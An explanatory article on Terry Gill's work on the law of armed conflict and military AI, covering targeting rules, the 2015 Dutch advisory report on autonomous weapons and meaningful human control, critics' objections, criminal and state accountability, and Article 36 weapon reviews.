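# Terry Gill on military AI, the law of armed conflict and human judgment in the use of force

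## Terry Gill's career and the law that governs targeting

Terry Douglas Gill (born 1952) is emeritus professor of military law at the University of Amsterdam. He works on the international law on the use of force and on international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, which governs how the parties to a conflict fight.

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to analyse intelligence and propose targets, and some weapons pick their own targets after launch. Governments and lawyers disagree about which of these decisions a person must take, who answers for an unlawful attack, and how a state should check such weapons before it uses them. Gill has taken part in this debate mostly through committees and research groups. He sat on the joint committee that prepared *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a report to the Dutch government from its Advisory Council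 on International Affairs (AIV) and its Advisory Committee on Public International Law (CAVV). He was later a supervisor of DILEMA, a research project on military AI at the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague.

### Career and expert groups

Gill comes from the United States and received his doctorate from Utrecht University in 1989. According to *prof. dr. T.D. Gill, 1952*, an entry in the University of Amsterdam's register of professors, his thesis was on litigation strategy in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice case over American support for armed rebels in Nicaragua. He taught public international law at Utrecht from 1985 to 2013 and held the chair in military law at Amsterdam from 1 September 2001 until September 2020. His inaugural lecture, given a year after he took the chair, was on what the attacks of 11 September 2001 meant for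 the law of military operations.

For much of that time he also taught the people who apply this law. According to his University of Amsterdam profile, Gill held a second chair, in military law, at the Netherlands Defence Academy from 2005 to July 2019 and contributed to several manuals that the Dutch armed forces use. He was editor in chief of the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law* from 2012 to September 2021.

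His work in expert groups matters more for the AI debate than these posts do. From 2003 to 2008 he belonged to a group that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Asser Institute convened to study when civilians lose protection from attack through "direct participation in hostilities". The ICRC published guidance on the question in 2009. Civilians lose that protection only for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. A farmer who fired a mortar last month and has since gone back to farming is protected again, although lawyers still disagree about people who repeatedly move between fighting and civilian life. Any soldier or computer program that sorts people into targets and non-targets has to apply this test, and the right answer for the same person can change within a day.

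Gill was also one of the experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual* (2013), on how international law applies to cyber warfare, and its successor *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which added cyber operations in peacetime. Neither manual is a treaty. The experts took rules that states had made for bombs and shells and worked out what they require of someone who attacks through a computer network. The 2015 report on autonomous weapons also starts from existing law. According to the CAVV's summary, the international law on the use of force in general applies to these weapons as well.

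Gill and Dieter Fleck edited *The Handbook of the International Law of Military Operations*. The second edition appeared in 2015, and a third should follow in early 2027. The book covers all the rules that bind a force on operations. IHL is one part of those rules, so a strike can comply with one body of law and still break another.

The fullest statement of targeting law with Gill's name on it is *The Conduct of Hostilities and International Humanitarian Law* (Gill, Geiß and colleagues, 2017). It presents the conclusions of a 26-member study group on the conduct of hostilities, which Gill chaired for the International Law Association, a scholarly society. Working groups wrote the drafts, and Gill edited them with the study group's two rapporteurs, Robin Geiß and Robert Heinsch.

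### When a state may use force

Suppose an army wants to shell an ammunition depot on the edge of a town, with houses across the road. *Jus ad bellum* governs when a state may use force against or in another state, while IHL governs how the army carries out the strike and binds both sides, whoever started the war. The ICRC (2017) keeps the two strictly separate: IHL gives no state a legal basis for going to war, and whether the resort to force was lawful depends only on *jus ad bellum*. An aggressor's gunners may take every care to spare the houses and comply with IHL while their state is still in breach of *jus ad bellum*.

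Gill (2024), in *Necessity and Proportionality ad bellum*, a set of lecture slides, argues that *jus ad bellum* continues to bind a state after it starts to fight, because its limits on self-defence would otherwise mean almost nothing. Some lawyers instead treat it as a question that a state answers once, at the start. A state that acts in self-defence must meet the conditions of necessity and proportionality. Necessity requires that an armed attack is under way, recurring or imminent, and that there is no feasible alternative to force. Proportionality limits the state to the force it needs to repel the attack and, where relevant, to forestall another from the same source in the near future. The defence must also be roughly commensurate with the scale of the attack, though casualties on the two sides need not match.

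They can therefore protect a target that IHL would allow the army to destroy. Suppose the enemy's attack consisted of one raid on a border post, and the depot supplies units on a different frontier that had no part in it. The depot is a lawful target under IHL, but on Gill's account *jus ad bellum* probably rules out the strike, because shelling the depot does nothing to ward off the attack. He had already written a chapter on the subject, *Some Considerations Concerning the Role of the Ius ad Bellum in Targeting* (2016), and he returned to it in *The Role of the jus ad bellum in the international legal system* (2026). He wrote all three works alone, so this is one of his best-documented positions. One consequence for automated targeting, which he does not draw in the slides, is that a sensor may identify the depot perfectly without settling whether *jus ad bellum* permits the strike, because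 that depends on the state of the wider conflict.

### What the army may hit, and how

Under IHL the army must first satisfy the rule of distinction, which allows attacks on military targets but not on civilians or civilian objects. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets two tests that an object must pass to be a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An army's ammunition depot passes the first test by its nature, even when nobody is drawing ammunition from it. A civilian fuel depot passes that test only through its location, purpose or use, for instance if enemy tanks refuel there.

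A building's status can change. Gill and colleagues give the example of a deserted barracks that now houses refugees, which will normally have stopped being a military objective. They conclude that a force must keep checking a proposed target and may not classify objects wholesale in advance. This poses a problem for any weapon that carries a fixed list of target types, because the list does not reflect changes since it was written.

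Because there are houses across the road, the commander must also consider proportionality in its IHL sense, which bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The commander has to count the deaths, injuries and damage that the shells would cause directly, as well as any reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, such as a fire that spreads from the exploding ammunition or a broken water main that closes a clinic. The military advantage is the enemy's loss of the ammunition. A hope that the explosion will shake the enemy government does not count, because a purely political or psychological gain is not a military advantage.

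Some commentators object that lives and military gains have no common measure. The study group replied that the law routinely requires weighing unlike things, as when human rights law requires balancing public order against individual freedom. That fairly answers the charge that the rule is unworkable, but it gives programmers no formula to copy. The standard is whether a reasonable military commander would have judged the expected harm excessive. The group drew here on the *Galić* judgment, in which the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected.

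The standard is objective, so sincerity is no defence for an assessment that no reasonable commander would make. The decision is judged on the information reasonably available at the time, even if a family had come home unnoticed an hour earlier and the commander had good grounds to believe that the houses were empty.

This test is easy to confuse with the *ad bellum* one, which concerns how much force a state needs to stop an attack on it. Gill and colleagues found signs of this confusion in the American defence department's report on the 1991 Gulf War, which suggested that commanders might also weigh civilian harm against the objectives of a whole campaign. The group insisted that the relevant advantage is that of a finite attack. Almost any number of deaths around the depot could look small if weighed against victory in the war.

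Even a proportionate strike requires precautions. The attacker must verify the target, choose means and timing that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Those in charge must do everything feasible to confirm that the building is a depot. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, both humanitarian and military, so better equipment brings heavier duties. A commander with live drone video can keep checking the target until the attack begins and while it is in progress. The law does not require this of a commander without such video, but an army that lacks the means to establish that the building is a military objective must not attack it.

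The study group said that how much checking a target needs should depend partly on the risk of confusion when identification rests mainly on "patterns of life", the routines that analysts infer from watching people over time. It should also depend on any record of past errors with similar sources or targets. Both factors apply readily to software that learns to recognise targets from surveillance data.

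The duty to take precautions also governs the choice of weapon. A commander must use a guided shell if it would spare the houses and its use is feasible, but no rule obliges an army to buy the most precise shells or to fire them every time. The safety of the gun crew counts in deciding what is feasible, but it does not automatically outrank the safety of the residents. The group extended this reasoning to cyber attacks, drone strikes and, briefly, the possible future use of increasingly autonomous weapons.

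The residents should also receive a warning in time to get away, unless circumstances do not permit one. The depot cannot move, but trucks might empty it overnight, so the commander has to weigh that risk against the lives a warning would save.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

So far, people have found, assessed and fired on the depot. Software can take over part of this work in two quite different ways.

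A decision-support system analyses data or recommends targets or actions, but a person decides what to do. It might compare satellite images with records of truck movements, mark a building as a probable ammunition store and estimate how many people live across the road. An officer then decides whether to fire on it.

The 2015 report defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once people decide to deploy it, selects and engages targets matching preset criteria, and whose attack nobody can stop after launch. Here the officer might send an armed drone into the district with a description of ammunition stores and military trucks. The drone's sensors and software determine which building it hits, and the officer may never have seen that building.

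The same image-recognition program could support a decision by labelling the building for an officer, or be part of an autonomous weapon in which the label itself triggers the attack. The two uses differ in when a person exercises judgment. With decision support, the officer judges this depot and these houses, but may rely on an analysis that nobody has time to check. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon has to judge earlier and more generally whether anything that fits the description, anywhere in the area and for as long as the weapon is active, would be a lawful target that could be attacked with acceptable harm to civilians.

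Both uses of AI have reached the battlefield. Sari (2026) describes how AI has been used in Ukraine for tasks ranging from intelligence analysis to target engagement, and to assist Israel's targeting in Gaza. The idea that computers should inform a commander's judgment is older. Gill's study group had recommended computer simulations as one way to foresee the indirect harm of an attack. In March 2026, Gill and three co-authors gave a more worried assessment in *The Evolving Architecture of the International Law of Military Operations*, a post on Articles of War, the blog of West Point's Lieber Institute. They wrote that the deeper legal challenge lies in decision support and targeting algorithms, despite the public's attention to "killer robots".

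### The evidence for Gill's views

That post is unusual, as no title in the publication list on Gill's University of Amsterdam page names AI or autonomous weapons. The closest are a 2017 chapter on remote warfare (with two co-authors), a chapter on cyber warfare that appeared in two editions, and a 2022 essay on what *jus ad bellum* might look like in 2040. The list is only a selection, and a work can discuss AI without naming it in the title, as the March 2026 post does. Still, the book that the post introduces also suggests that Gill concentrates on other subjects. In *A Research Agenda for Military Law* (Ducheine, Gill and colleagues, 2026), Klaudia Klonowska and Jonathan Kwik wrote the chapter on AI, while Gill wrote about *jus ad bellum* and, with Hans Boddens Hosang, about how to reconcile the different legal obligations that apply to military operations.

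His views on AI therefore have to be pieced together from three kinds of source, which carry different weight. His own publications are the best evidence of what he thinks, but they deal mainly with the general law, and he has seldom applied that law to AI in work he published alone.

DILEMA, by contrast, is directly on the subject. The Asser Institute (2023) presents it as research on designing international law and ethics into military AI. But a supervisor can advise and criticise researchers without agreeing with them, so the project's findings are those of the researchers who published them, and not necessarily Gill's.

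The 2015 report falls between the two. Gill was one of four CAVV members on the joint committee, and his name on the report is good evidence that he could accept its conclusions, but not of which passages he drafted or would have worded differently. A joint report can leave out its members' individual views, as the one from his International Law Association group did. Its members could not agree on a number of issues, including whether civilians who volunteer as human shields are taking a direct part in hostilities. The published report records that split but not which side each member, including the chair, took.

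## The 2015 Dutch report: human control over the whole targeting process

On 7 April 2015 the Dutch ministers of Foreign Affairs and Defence, Bert Koenders and Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, asked the AIV and the CAVV for advice on autonomous weapons. The Dutch armed forces were not developing any and had no plans to, but states had begun to discuss them at the United Nations and campaigners were calling for a ban. The ministers asked what military use such weapons might have, how they would affect accountability, and whether a moratorium made sense. They also asked whether the CAVV still held a view it had taken two years earlier.

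That view appears in the CAVV's *Armed drones* (2013), a report on when international law allows drone attacks. The CAVV concluded that armed drones are not prohibited weapons and fall under the same rules as fighter aircraft and artillery. In *Kabinetsreactie op advies nr. 23*, Timmermans and Hennis-Plasschaert (2013) gave the cabinet's agreement and repeated the CAVV's point that a drone can wait above a target until an attack would do less harm to civilians. The CAVV had also written that the same law governs any weapon system, "whether or not it is wholly or partly autonomous", so in 2015 it was partly reviewing its own work.

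Marcel Urlings, a retired lieutenant general, chaired the eight-member joint committee of the AIV and CAVV on which Gill sat. The committee consulted four outside experts, including Miriam Struyk of PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that had helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. The full CAVV adopted the joint text on 12 October 2015, ten days after the AIV did.

### In, on and out of the loop

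The committee began with a common way of sorting weapons by people's role in selecting and attacking targets. With a human "in the loop", a person selects the target and the weapon only carries out the attack, as guided missiles have done for decades. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects its targets while a person watches and can step in. The Goalkeeper, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, and the Patriot air-defence system both work this way. With a human "out of the loop", the weapon selects its targets and nobody can halt the attack.

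The committee called a weapon autonomous only if the human is out of the loop. Few such weapons existed in 2015. The best known was the Israeli Harpy, an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for enemy radars and attacks those that match its programmed criteria. Its operators know what kind of target it will hit, and roughly where and when, but not which one.

Other definitions are broader. *Filling the Empty Box*, a 2019 essay on human control by Amoroso and Tamburrini, cites the American defence department and the ICRC's condition that the weapon be able to select and engage targets without human intervention. This condition does not specify whether anyone can stop the attack, so a Patriot battery that picks its own targets may also meet it.

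The committee then objected that "the loop" has two meanings. In the narrow loop, someone or something selects and engages a specific target. The wider loop is the whole targeting process, in which people set the objective, choose the type of target and the weapon, limit the area and the time, and consider the danger to civilians. Nobody is in the Harpy's narrow loop after launch, but people have made all these choices beforehand. The committee even argued that the weapon itself makes no decisions, because it only applies human rules to what its sensors pick up.

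The committee called a weapon "fully autonomous" only if it ran the entire targeting process, from formulating the military objective to choosing the time and place of its own deployment. Only such a weapon would leave people "beyond the wider loop".

On this account, the commander decides to use force at launch, and that decision covers every radar a Harpy may find. The commander must know how likely the weapon is to misidentify a signal and whether its criteria could include false targets. A commander who uses it in an unsuitable situation is accountable for the consequences.

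### The six phases of targeting

The committee set out the six phases of NATO's targeting process, and the legal rules that matter most in each, to show what people do in the wider loop. Suppose a force wants to open a safe route for its aircraft and considers sending a Harpy-type weapon against radars on enemy warships far out at sea.

1. The command sets the desired end state and its objectives, here a safe route. IHL serves mainly as a guideline in this phase, but the objectives must already comply with it, with *jus ad bellum* and with any mandate.
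2. The staff identify and rank targets. Distinction is paramount. They establish that the warships' radars are military objectives, and they list what the force may not attack, such as a hospital ship.
3. They compare the targets with the available weapons. Distinction and precautions both count, so they have to ask whether the weapon can tell a warship's radar from a ferry's.
4. The commander decides and assigns forces, with proportionality and precautions to the fore. This phase includes a detailed estimate of harm to civilians.
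5. The unit plans the mission in detail and activates the weapon. Proportionality and precautions remain central, and the plan must allow as far as possible for unexpected events.
6. The force assesses the result, including any reports of civilian harm and whether it complied with IHL. The findings feed into later operations.

The committee warned that real targeting rarely follows such clear steps, and that a rule may matter in several phases at once. Gill's later work applies *jus ad bellum* to individual targets as well as to objectives.

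The plan raises few legal problems far out at sea. The committee thought that attacks on the high seas, under water, in the air or in sparsely populated areas would generally satisfy IHL. If the radars are instead on army trucks near a coastal town, the weapon and the type of target are much the same, but a nearby airport may have a radar with a similar signal, and a truck may park beside a block of flats. Better criteria might exclude the airport, but they would not settle whether destroying the truck is worth the expected deaths in the flats. The commander would have to judge that in advance for every place where a truck might stop.

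The committee cited four factors that, according to the British NGO Article 36, increase the risk to civilians and reduce human control: a longer operating time, a wider area, a broader target description, and more people and objects in the area that might match that description. The commander near the town could therefore shorten the search, shrink the area or narrow the signal that triggers an attack, and could send soldiers to observe the trucks. If the commander still cannot estimate the effect on civilians, the weapon must not be launched.

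The committee was much stricter about policing. Police can usually arrest someone instead of killing them, and human rights law limits lethal force more tightly than IHL does. Using an autonomous weapon to kill outside actual hostilities would almost always break human rights law, and if lethal force is unavoidable in those situations, people should always control it.

### Meaningful human control

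The committee made meaningful human control the test of whether a weapon and its use are acceptable, and took the standard's three components from a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. First, people must make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. Second, they must know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to ensure that the attack is lawful. Third, the weapon's design must support sound use, and the armed force must test the weapon in realistic conditions and train its users.

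Someone who presses a button whenever it lights up, without any other information, does not exercise such control. A pilot who fires at an aircraft without seeing it may still exercise it, if the instruments give enough information for a lawful decision. The committee required more detailed knowledge for an autonomous weapon than for an ordinary one, because the commander cannot follow each attack closely. But none of the three components requires a person to approve each target or to be able to call the weapon back.

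The committee considered "judgment" and "predictability" as alternative standards. It accepted that control always includes judgment, but a commander can exercise judgment without having control. The weapon and its surroundings must also be predictable enough for a commander to foresee what might happen, but the committee found predictability too limited to replace control. It also had a diplomatic reason for choosing meaningful human control, since it saw an international consensus forming around that standard. Four years later, Amoroso and Tamburrini called the requirement "little more than an empty box" and found that the consensus did not extend to its content.

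The distinction between judgment and control creates a problem for the committee's argument. According to the committee, a commander who considers launching an autonomous weapon is judging whether to give up further direct control over selecting and engaging targets. After launch, people influence the attack only through the limits they set beforehand. This influence is real, but it looks closer to what the committee called judgment than to what it called control.

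The committee saw no need to make meaningful human control a new legal norm. It thought the standard already follows from existing law and military practice, because people who must apply distinction, proportionality and precautions need enough control to do so. It also found no rule or principle of IHL that forbids killing by an autonomous weapon as such, and it pointed out that armies have fought from a distance since the ballista. It proposed that states use the standard in their legal reviews of new weapons. It also wanted a guide to the existing law, which states could draw up under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which they had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014.

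### Forecasts and the case against a moratorium

Much of the argument depends on weapons being unable to apply the three targeting rules themselves. The committee focused on the ten years to 2025 and expected that people would have to apply all three rules throughout.

The report's firmest predictions were about distinguishing between people. According to the report, no weapon in the foreseeable future would be able to tell a civilian taking part in hostilities from one firing into the air at a wedding, or a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or has surrendered. Weapons would almost certainly fail to apply the ICRC's criteria for direct participation in hostilities. Telling military objects from civilian ones was easier, and existing weapons could already do it in some circumstances.

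The forecast about surrender needs a qualification, because the committee also described a South Korean sentry robot, the SGR-A1, that recognises raised arms as surrender and then holds its fire. The robot only has to detect one simple gesture in a buffer zone closed to civilians, which is much easier than recognising surrender in a crowded street. Still, the example suggests that whether a machine can recognise surrender depends as much on where it is used as on its technical ability.

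The committee thought it highly unlikely, at least in most situations, that weapons would be able to assess proportionality within ten years, which means weighing military advantage against civilian harm. A computer can estimate the number of casualties, but the value of an advantage is partly subjective and can change quickly. The committee similarly expected that, in the vast majority of cases, weapons would need human help to take precautions, namely to verify a target, choose the timing or cancel an attack. It dismissed as hypothetical the question of whether weapons might one day do all this themselves, because the law would require the same of any attack.

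The committee was less sure about what would happen beyond the ten years. It considered fully autonomous weapons, in its own sense of the term, unlikely for several decades, and it doubted that any state would want them. But it accepted that people might lose control unintentionally, either because weapons learned from experience and rewrote their own rules, or because computers that had taken over command functions activated weapons by accident. If people could no longer predict what a weapon would do, they would no longer have meaningful human control over it, and the committee held that nobody should use it.

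These expectations were one reason the committee considered a moratorium inadvisable. Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had proposed in 2013 that states suspend the testing, production and use of lethal autonomous robots until they agreed on rules. IHL bans weapons that cannot distinguish military from civilian targets, that cause unnecessary suffering or whose effects nobody can control, and autonomous weapons do not automatically fall into any of these categories. As long as people remained in the wider loop, they could ensure that each use was lawful. The committee also wanted research to continue, partly so that governments would understand the technology.

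The committee also considered a moratorium unfeasible. Much of the software comes from civilian industry and has peaceful uses, so inspectors could not look for it as they look for plutonium or uranium. Credible inspections would have to include civilian companies, which perhaps few governments would accept. States had not agreed on a definition, so it was unclear what a moratorium would cover. By the committee's count, only five states supported a moratorium or ban at the CCW meeting of April 2015: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan.

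The practical objections to a moratorium are stronger than the claim that it was unnecessary. That claim depended on the forecasts and on a disputed idea of control, whereas civilian software would be hard to police regardless of what weapons could do. The committee accepted that progress in AI might change its answer and advised the government to revisit the report after five years.

### Objections to the wider loop

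The NGO Article 36, named after the treaty provision on weapon reviews, wanted human control over each individual attack. Another NGO, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), held that a commander should have full awareness of the target area, should be able to react to changes since the planning stage, and must be able to suspend or abort the attack quickly. The Dutch report defined autonomous weapons as weapons that nobody can stop once launched, so this last condition would rule out all of them.

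The committee replied that people have used weapons without perfect, real-time awareness since the invention of the catapult, and that only modern weapons allow anyone to redirect a projectile or abort an attack. This is a good answer to the demand for full awareness, which would rule out most artillery fire in history, but a weaker one to the demand for a way to stop an attack. A catapult crew chose what to aim at, and the stone landed within seconds. The person who launches a Harpy does not choose the particular radar it will attack, and the weapon may search long enough for the situation on the ground to change.

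Commanders must also take more precautions when more are feasible, as in the case of the commander with live drone video. By the same reasoning, a commander who has a weapon that can be called back needs a good reason to choose one that can't.

The committee noted that the crew of a fast defensive system may have no time to prevent a mistaken engagement, although they can shut the system down afterwards. In such cases, careful planning may protect civilians better than a half-second chance to veto an attack. By 2015, even Heyns saw some promise in the idea that people exercise a form of control when they program a weapon to operate in a defined area for a limited time.

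Amoroso and Tamburrini call the Dutch approach overly permissive. They accept that it may work for deliberate targeting, where planners know in advance that a military objective exists and where it is, but find it largely unhelpful for dynamic targeting, where a force pursues targets as they appear, and for weapons that loiter in search of targets. The state still owes civilians a duty of care after launch, but its soldiers can no longer do anything to fulfil it.

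They also reject a single strict rule for every weapon. By default, they want a person to choose the target, with internationally agreed exceptions for cases such as defensive systems that shoot down rockets under human supervision. They always treat loitering as a reason for more control, so they would be wary of the radar-hunting weapon even over open sea, where the committee saw little difficulty. The committee's case is convincing there as long as little can change between activation and attack, but it is much less convincing near the town. The committee had acknowledged that control becomes harder when a weapon travels through changing surroundings for a long time.

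The committee had consulted PAX's programme director, but PAX was not persuaded. In a reply that November, PAX (2015) called the loop a loophole and argued that the committee placed control so early in the process that no meaningful control remained over selecting and attacking the target. It also complained that the committee seemed to have defined the problem away, because existing autonomous weapons passed the test and, according to the committee, no state was likely to want the weapons that would fail it. This is a fair criticism of the test, but it overlooks how much the committee left to the ordinary rules of IHL, under which many uses of an acceptable weapon would still be unlawful.

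PAX's main objection was ethical. It held that a person must make the final decision over life and death, even if machines could one day comply with IHL. The committee answered such concerns by pointing to the human intention behind every deployment. That intention shows that someone meant to use lethal force, but not that anyone decided to kill the particular person killed, which was PAX's concern.

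PAX also considered the ten-year horizon too short. It cited an open letter in which some 3,000 researchers in AI and robotics warned that autonomous weapons could be feasible within years, not decades. The committee's longer estimate concerned only weapons that run the whole targeting process, so the two forecasts conflict less than PAX suggested. An article in Armex (2016), a Dutch defence magazine, defended the ten-year limit on the grounds that people can still foresee that far ahead to some extent.

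PAX had a stronger argument when it criticised the report's narrow focus on the Netherlands. The committee had written little about the spread of these weapons, an arms race or their use by armed groups, and PAX asked what would happen if they were used against the Netherlands. It also pointed out that states had banned cluster munitions and blinding lasers by treaty even though IHL already restricted their use. Those precedents undermine the claim that existing law makes new rules unnecessary, but they do not settle how to define what to ban.

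For the government, Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert (2016) adopted the committee's definition and the wider loop in *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, agreed that no new rules were necessary, and repeated the committee's case against a moratorium. They also rejected in advance the development and use of fully autonomous weapons, arguing that these could not comply with international law. In *Killer robots het kabinet ziet het probleem niet* (2016), PAX fundamentally disagreed and again demanded human control over selection and attack.

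In the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the green party GroenLinks wanted people to be at least "on the loop". The cabinet answered that autonomous weapons, if used responsibly, are under meaningful human control, and that "killer robots" are fully autonomous weapons. It later told the Tweede Kamer that its position was still based largely on the 2015 report and that it would reconsider after receiving the update, which the AIV and the CAVV published in December 2021.

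## Accountability, weapon reviews and the 2021 call for a ban

Campaigners for a ban also argued that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap, in which no person is responsible for an unlawful act a weapon commits. The 2015 committee, which included Gill, answered that accountability shifts to other people. When a rifleman shoots a civilian, an inquiry starts with the person who chose the target. Nobody chooses the individual target of an autonomous weapon, so the AIV and the CAVV placed accountability primarily with the commander who decides to deploy it and the soldier who activates it.

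The committee also did not accept as an excuse that hours had passed between launch and attack, or that the weapon was too complex for anyone to foresee what it would do. It saw both as reasons for a commander to show more restraint before launch. It thought a true accountability gap could arise only with weapons beyond all human control, which it did not expect for decades.

### Liability for a strike on an airport

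Suppose a commander sends a Harpy-type weapon against army radars near the coastal town, but it instead destroys the civilian airport's radar and kills two air traffic controllers. Criminal liability depends mostly on what the commander knew and intended.

If the commander had the airport's signal entered as a target, ordinary criminal law covers the case, and the weapon's programming may help prove intent. The same law covers hackers who redirect the weapon, although prosecutors may struggle to prove their guilt.

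Now suppose the commander wanted to hit only the army radars, knew that the airport's signal was similar and launched anyway. Under Dutch law, as the committee described it, commanders are liable for a war crime if they knowingly accept a substantial risk that their actions will result in one. Lawyers call this state of mind *dolus eventualis*, and the committee treated it as recklessness. Its two examples were using a weapon in a type of situation it wasn't designed for and leaving it to badly trained operators. For the second, it cited a claims commission that held Eritrea responsible for bombing Mekele airport in Ethiopia with "utterly inexperienced" pilots. That ruling was about a state, so it gives only indirect support for convicting an individual.

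The International Criminal Court (ICC) may apply a stricter test. Under Article 30 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, a person must mean to cause a consequence or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A commander who expected the weapon to find the army radars, but accepted some chance that it would hit the airport, may not meet that test. The committee reported that most scholars think Article 30 excludes *dolus eventualis*, and that the court's case law is generally moving the same way. It conceded that, if they are right, there would be an accountability gap at the ICC.

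Its answer was that the judges could still read Article 30 more broadly, and that every national legal system punishes some form of *dolus eventualis*. The second point helps only if a national court prosecutes. The gap would matter when states fail to try their own people, and the ICC exists largely for those cases.

Later work offers some support for the broader reading. In 2021 the AIV and the CAVV considered it arguable that international criminal law already includes *dolus eventualis*, citing an article published that year by the lawyer Marta Bo on the war crime of attacking civilians. On this view, a court could convict operators who foresaw and accepted the risk that the weapon would attack civilians. They would not be guilty if the weapon hit a military target and the civilian deaths were proportionate.

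The 2015 committee was less clear about the liability of a commander who never thought about the airport. It first said that commanders were liable if they "should have known" that a launch could lead to war crimes, but then described a Dutch test that requires them to have knowingly accepted the risk. Punishing carelessness alone would require a negligence standard. According to the 2021 report, international criminal law has not adopted one, although some national codes have, and Dutch law punishes culpable homicide.

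Even if the commander's superiors had no part in the launch, the doctrine of command responsibility makes them liable for crimes by forces under their command if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A weapon does not count as a subordinate, because nobody can punish a machine. Superiors are therefore liable under the doctrine only for another person's crimes, such as those of an officer they allowed to use the weapon for war crimes. The committee expected difficulties where operators understand a weapon far better than their commander does. The 2021 report suggests that commanders may then be at fault for making too little effort to find out how the weapon performs.

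The committee argued that accountability always leads back to the decision to deploy a weapon, but this argument is weakest when everyone has been careful. Suppose the weapon had passed its tests and its criteria excluded the airport, but a hacker or a faulty sensor sent it there anyway. The committee saw no fundamental difference from the failure of an ordinary weapon, though it accepted that failures become likelier as weapons grow more complex and armies link them together. If the commander knew of a significant risk of failure, the launch may still have been reckless. Otherwise, the decision to launch could cause a death without anyone having committed a crime.

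Investigators would also have to establish which of these things had happened. Philip Alston, a former UN special rapporteur, had complained that existing unmanned weapons stored no information to help them do so. The committee noted that an onboard recorder could send data to a database, much as a flight recorder preserves evidence of a crash.

The state may be responsible even if no individual is guilty, because nobody has to prove that the state intended the harm. According to the committee, a state must buy weapons from reliable producers, test them adequately, and train its commanders well enough to anticipate what the weapons will do. Bérénice Boutin's 2023 article on state responsibility for military AI also covers the period before deployment, when a state may fail to ensure that a system it develops or buys complies with international law.

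The controllers' families would still find it hard to get compensation. They would need a court with jurisdiction over the claim, the foreign state might plead immunity, and a judgment in their favour might be impossible to enforce. The committee rightly called these general problems with suing states, but it acknowledged that they are likely to arise with autonomous weapons, because the victims and the state will often be under different legal systems.

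### The dispute with Human Rights Watch

Six months before the Dutch report, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic reached the opposite conclusion in *Mind the Gap* (2015). They accepted that courts could convict someone who deliberately used a fully autonomous weapon to commit a crime. They expected commanders to escape conviction in most other cases, because a commander could neither foresee nor prevent what the weapon did. They also thought civil claims would usually fail, at least in the United States, where the law gives the armed forces and their contractors immunity.

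The Dutch committee agreed with much of this. It cited *Mind the Gap* for the point that a weapon cannot be a subordinate, and it had its own doubts about civil claims. They disagree mainly about the commander who launches a weapon without being able to predict its behaviour. Human Rights Watch treats the unpredictability as a defence for the commander, while the Dutch committee says that launching such a weapon can itself be an offence. The committee has the better argument when the commander knows that the weapon is unpredictable, but its argument does little to establish responsibility when a weapon has behaved well in every test and then fails.

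Such accidents happen with ordinary weapons too, and courts do not normally convict anyone when a well-maintained missile's guidance system fails. Autonomy may make such cases more common, because the more a weapon does after launch, the more of its mistakes may be ones that no particular person should have foreseen.

The two sides also defined fully autonomous weapons differently. *Mind the Gap* includes any weapon with a human out of the loop, and any whose human supervision is so limited that it makes no real difference. The Harpy falls under that definition. Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert quoted it in their letter of reply in March 2016, but based their answer on the Dutch definition, under which people in the wider loop keep meaningful human control over a Harpy and no gap arises. They added that they rejected fully autonomous weapons as they themselves defined them. The ministers stressed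 that soldiers must be trained before they use autonomous weapons, as the crews of the Goalkeeper and the Patriot already are, but they did not answer the argument about commanders who cannot foresee what a weapon will do.

### Weapon reviews under Article 36

Whether a commander should have foreseen the strike on the airport depends partly on what the state learned about the weapon beforehand. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". In the Netherlands, the Advisory Committee on International Law and the Use of Conventional Weapons, known by its Dutch initials, AIRCW, advises the defence minister on that question. A June 2014 decision made it responsible for all non-nuclear weapons and munitions and for methods of warfare. Its members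 come from the armed forces and the defence ministry, but it may consult research institutes, arms companies and NGOs.

A reviewer first asks whether the weapon belongs to a banned category, for instance because its effects are uncontrollable. The review can also show where an army could use the weapon lawfully. Reviewers might approve a radar-hunting weapon for the open sea and advise against using it near airports. A commander who ignored that advice would find it hard to deny knowing the risk, so the review would make recklessness easier to prove.

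The 2015 committee wanted reviewers to use meaningful human control as their benchmark. Autonomy alone does not put a weapon in any banned category, so checking only against those categories would miss what is new about these weapons. Reviewers should also examine whether the design gives people enough control to ensure compliance with the law, for example by presenting the relevant information clearly and in time for a decision. This is a sensible addition, but the committee did not specify how much control is enough, although it did urge states to agree on a precise definition.

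It also recommended that manufacturers and buyers test weapons thoroughly in realistic surroundings, to show how they behave in different conditions and to inform the commanders who would use them. It said the Netherlands should press more states to carry out reviews, be more open about the outcomes and share good practice as far as secrecy allows. Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert replied that realistic testing was already policy. They promised that whenever the Netherlands acquired a weapon with autonomous functions, it would state explicitly that the AIRCW had reviewed the weapon.

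Article 36 does not require states to publish their weapon reviews, but outsiders have good reason to want to see them when the reviewers work for the ministry buying the weapon. The Netherlands does publish the AIRCW's recommendations. In 2021 the AIV and the CAVV asked the government to make them easier to find and to issue them in English as well. They also wanted other states to write the duty to review weapons into national law, possibly with a duty to publish.

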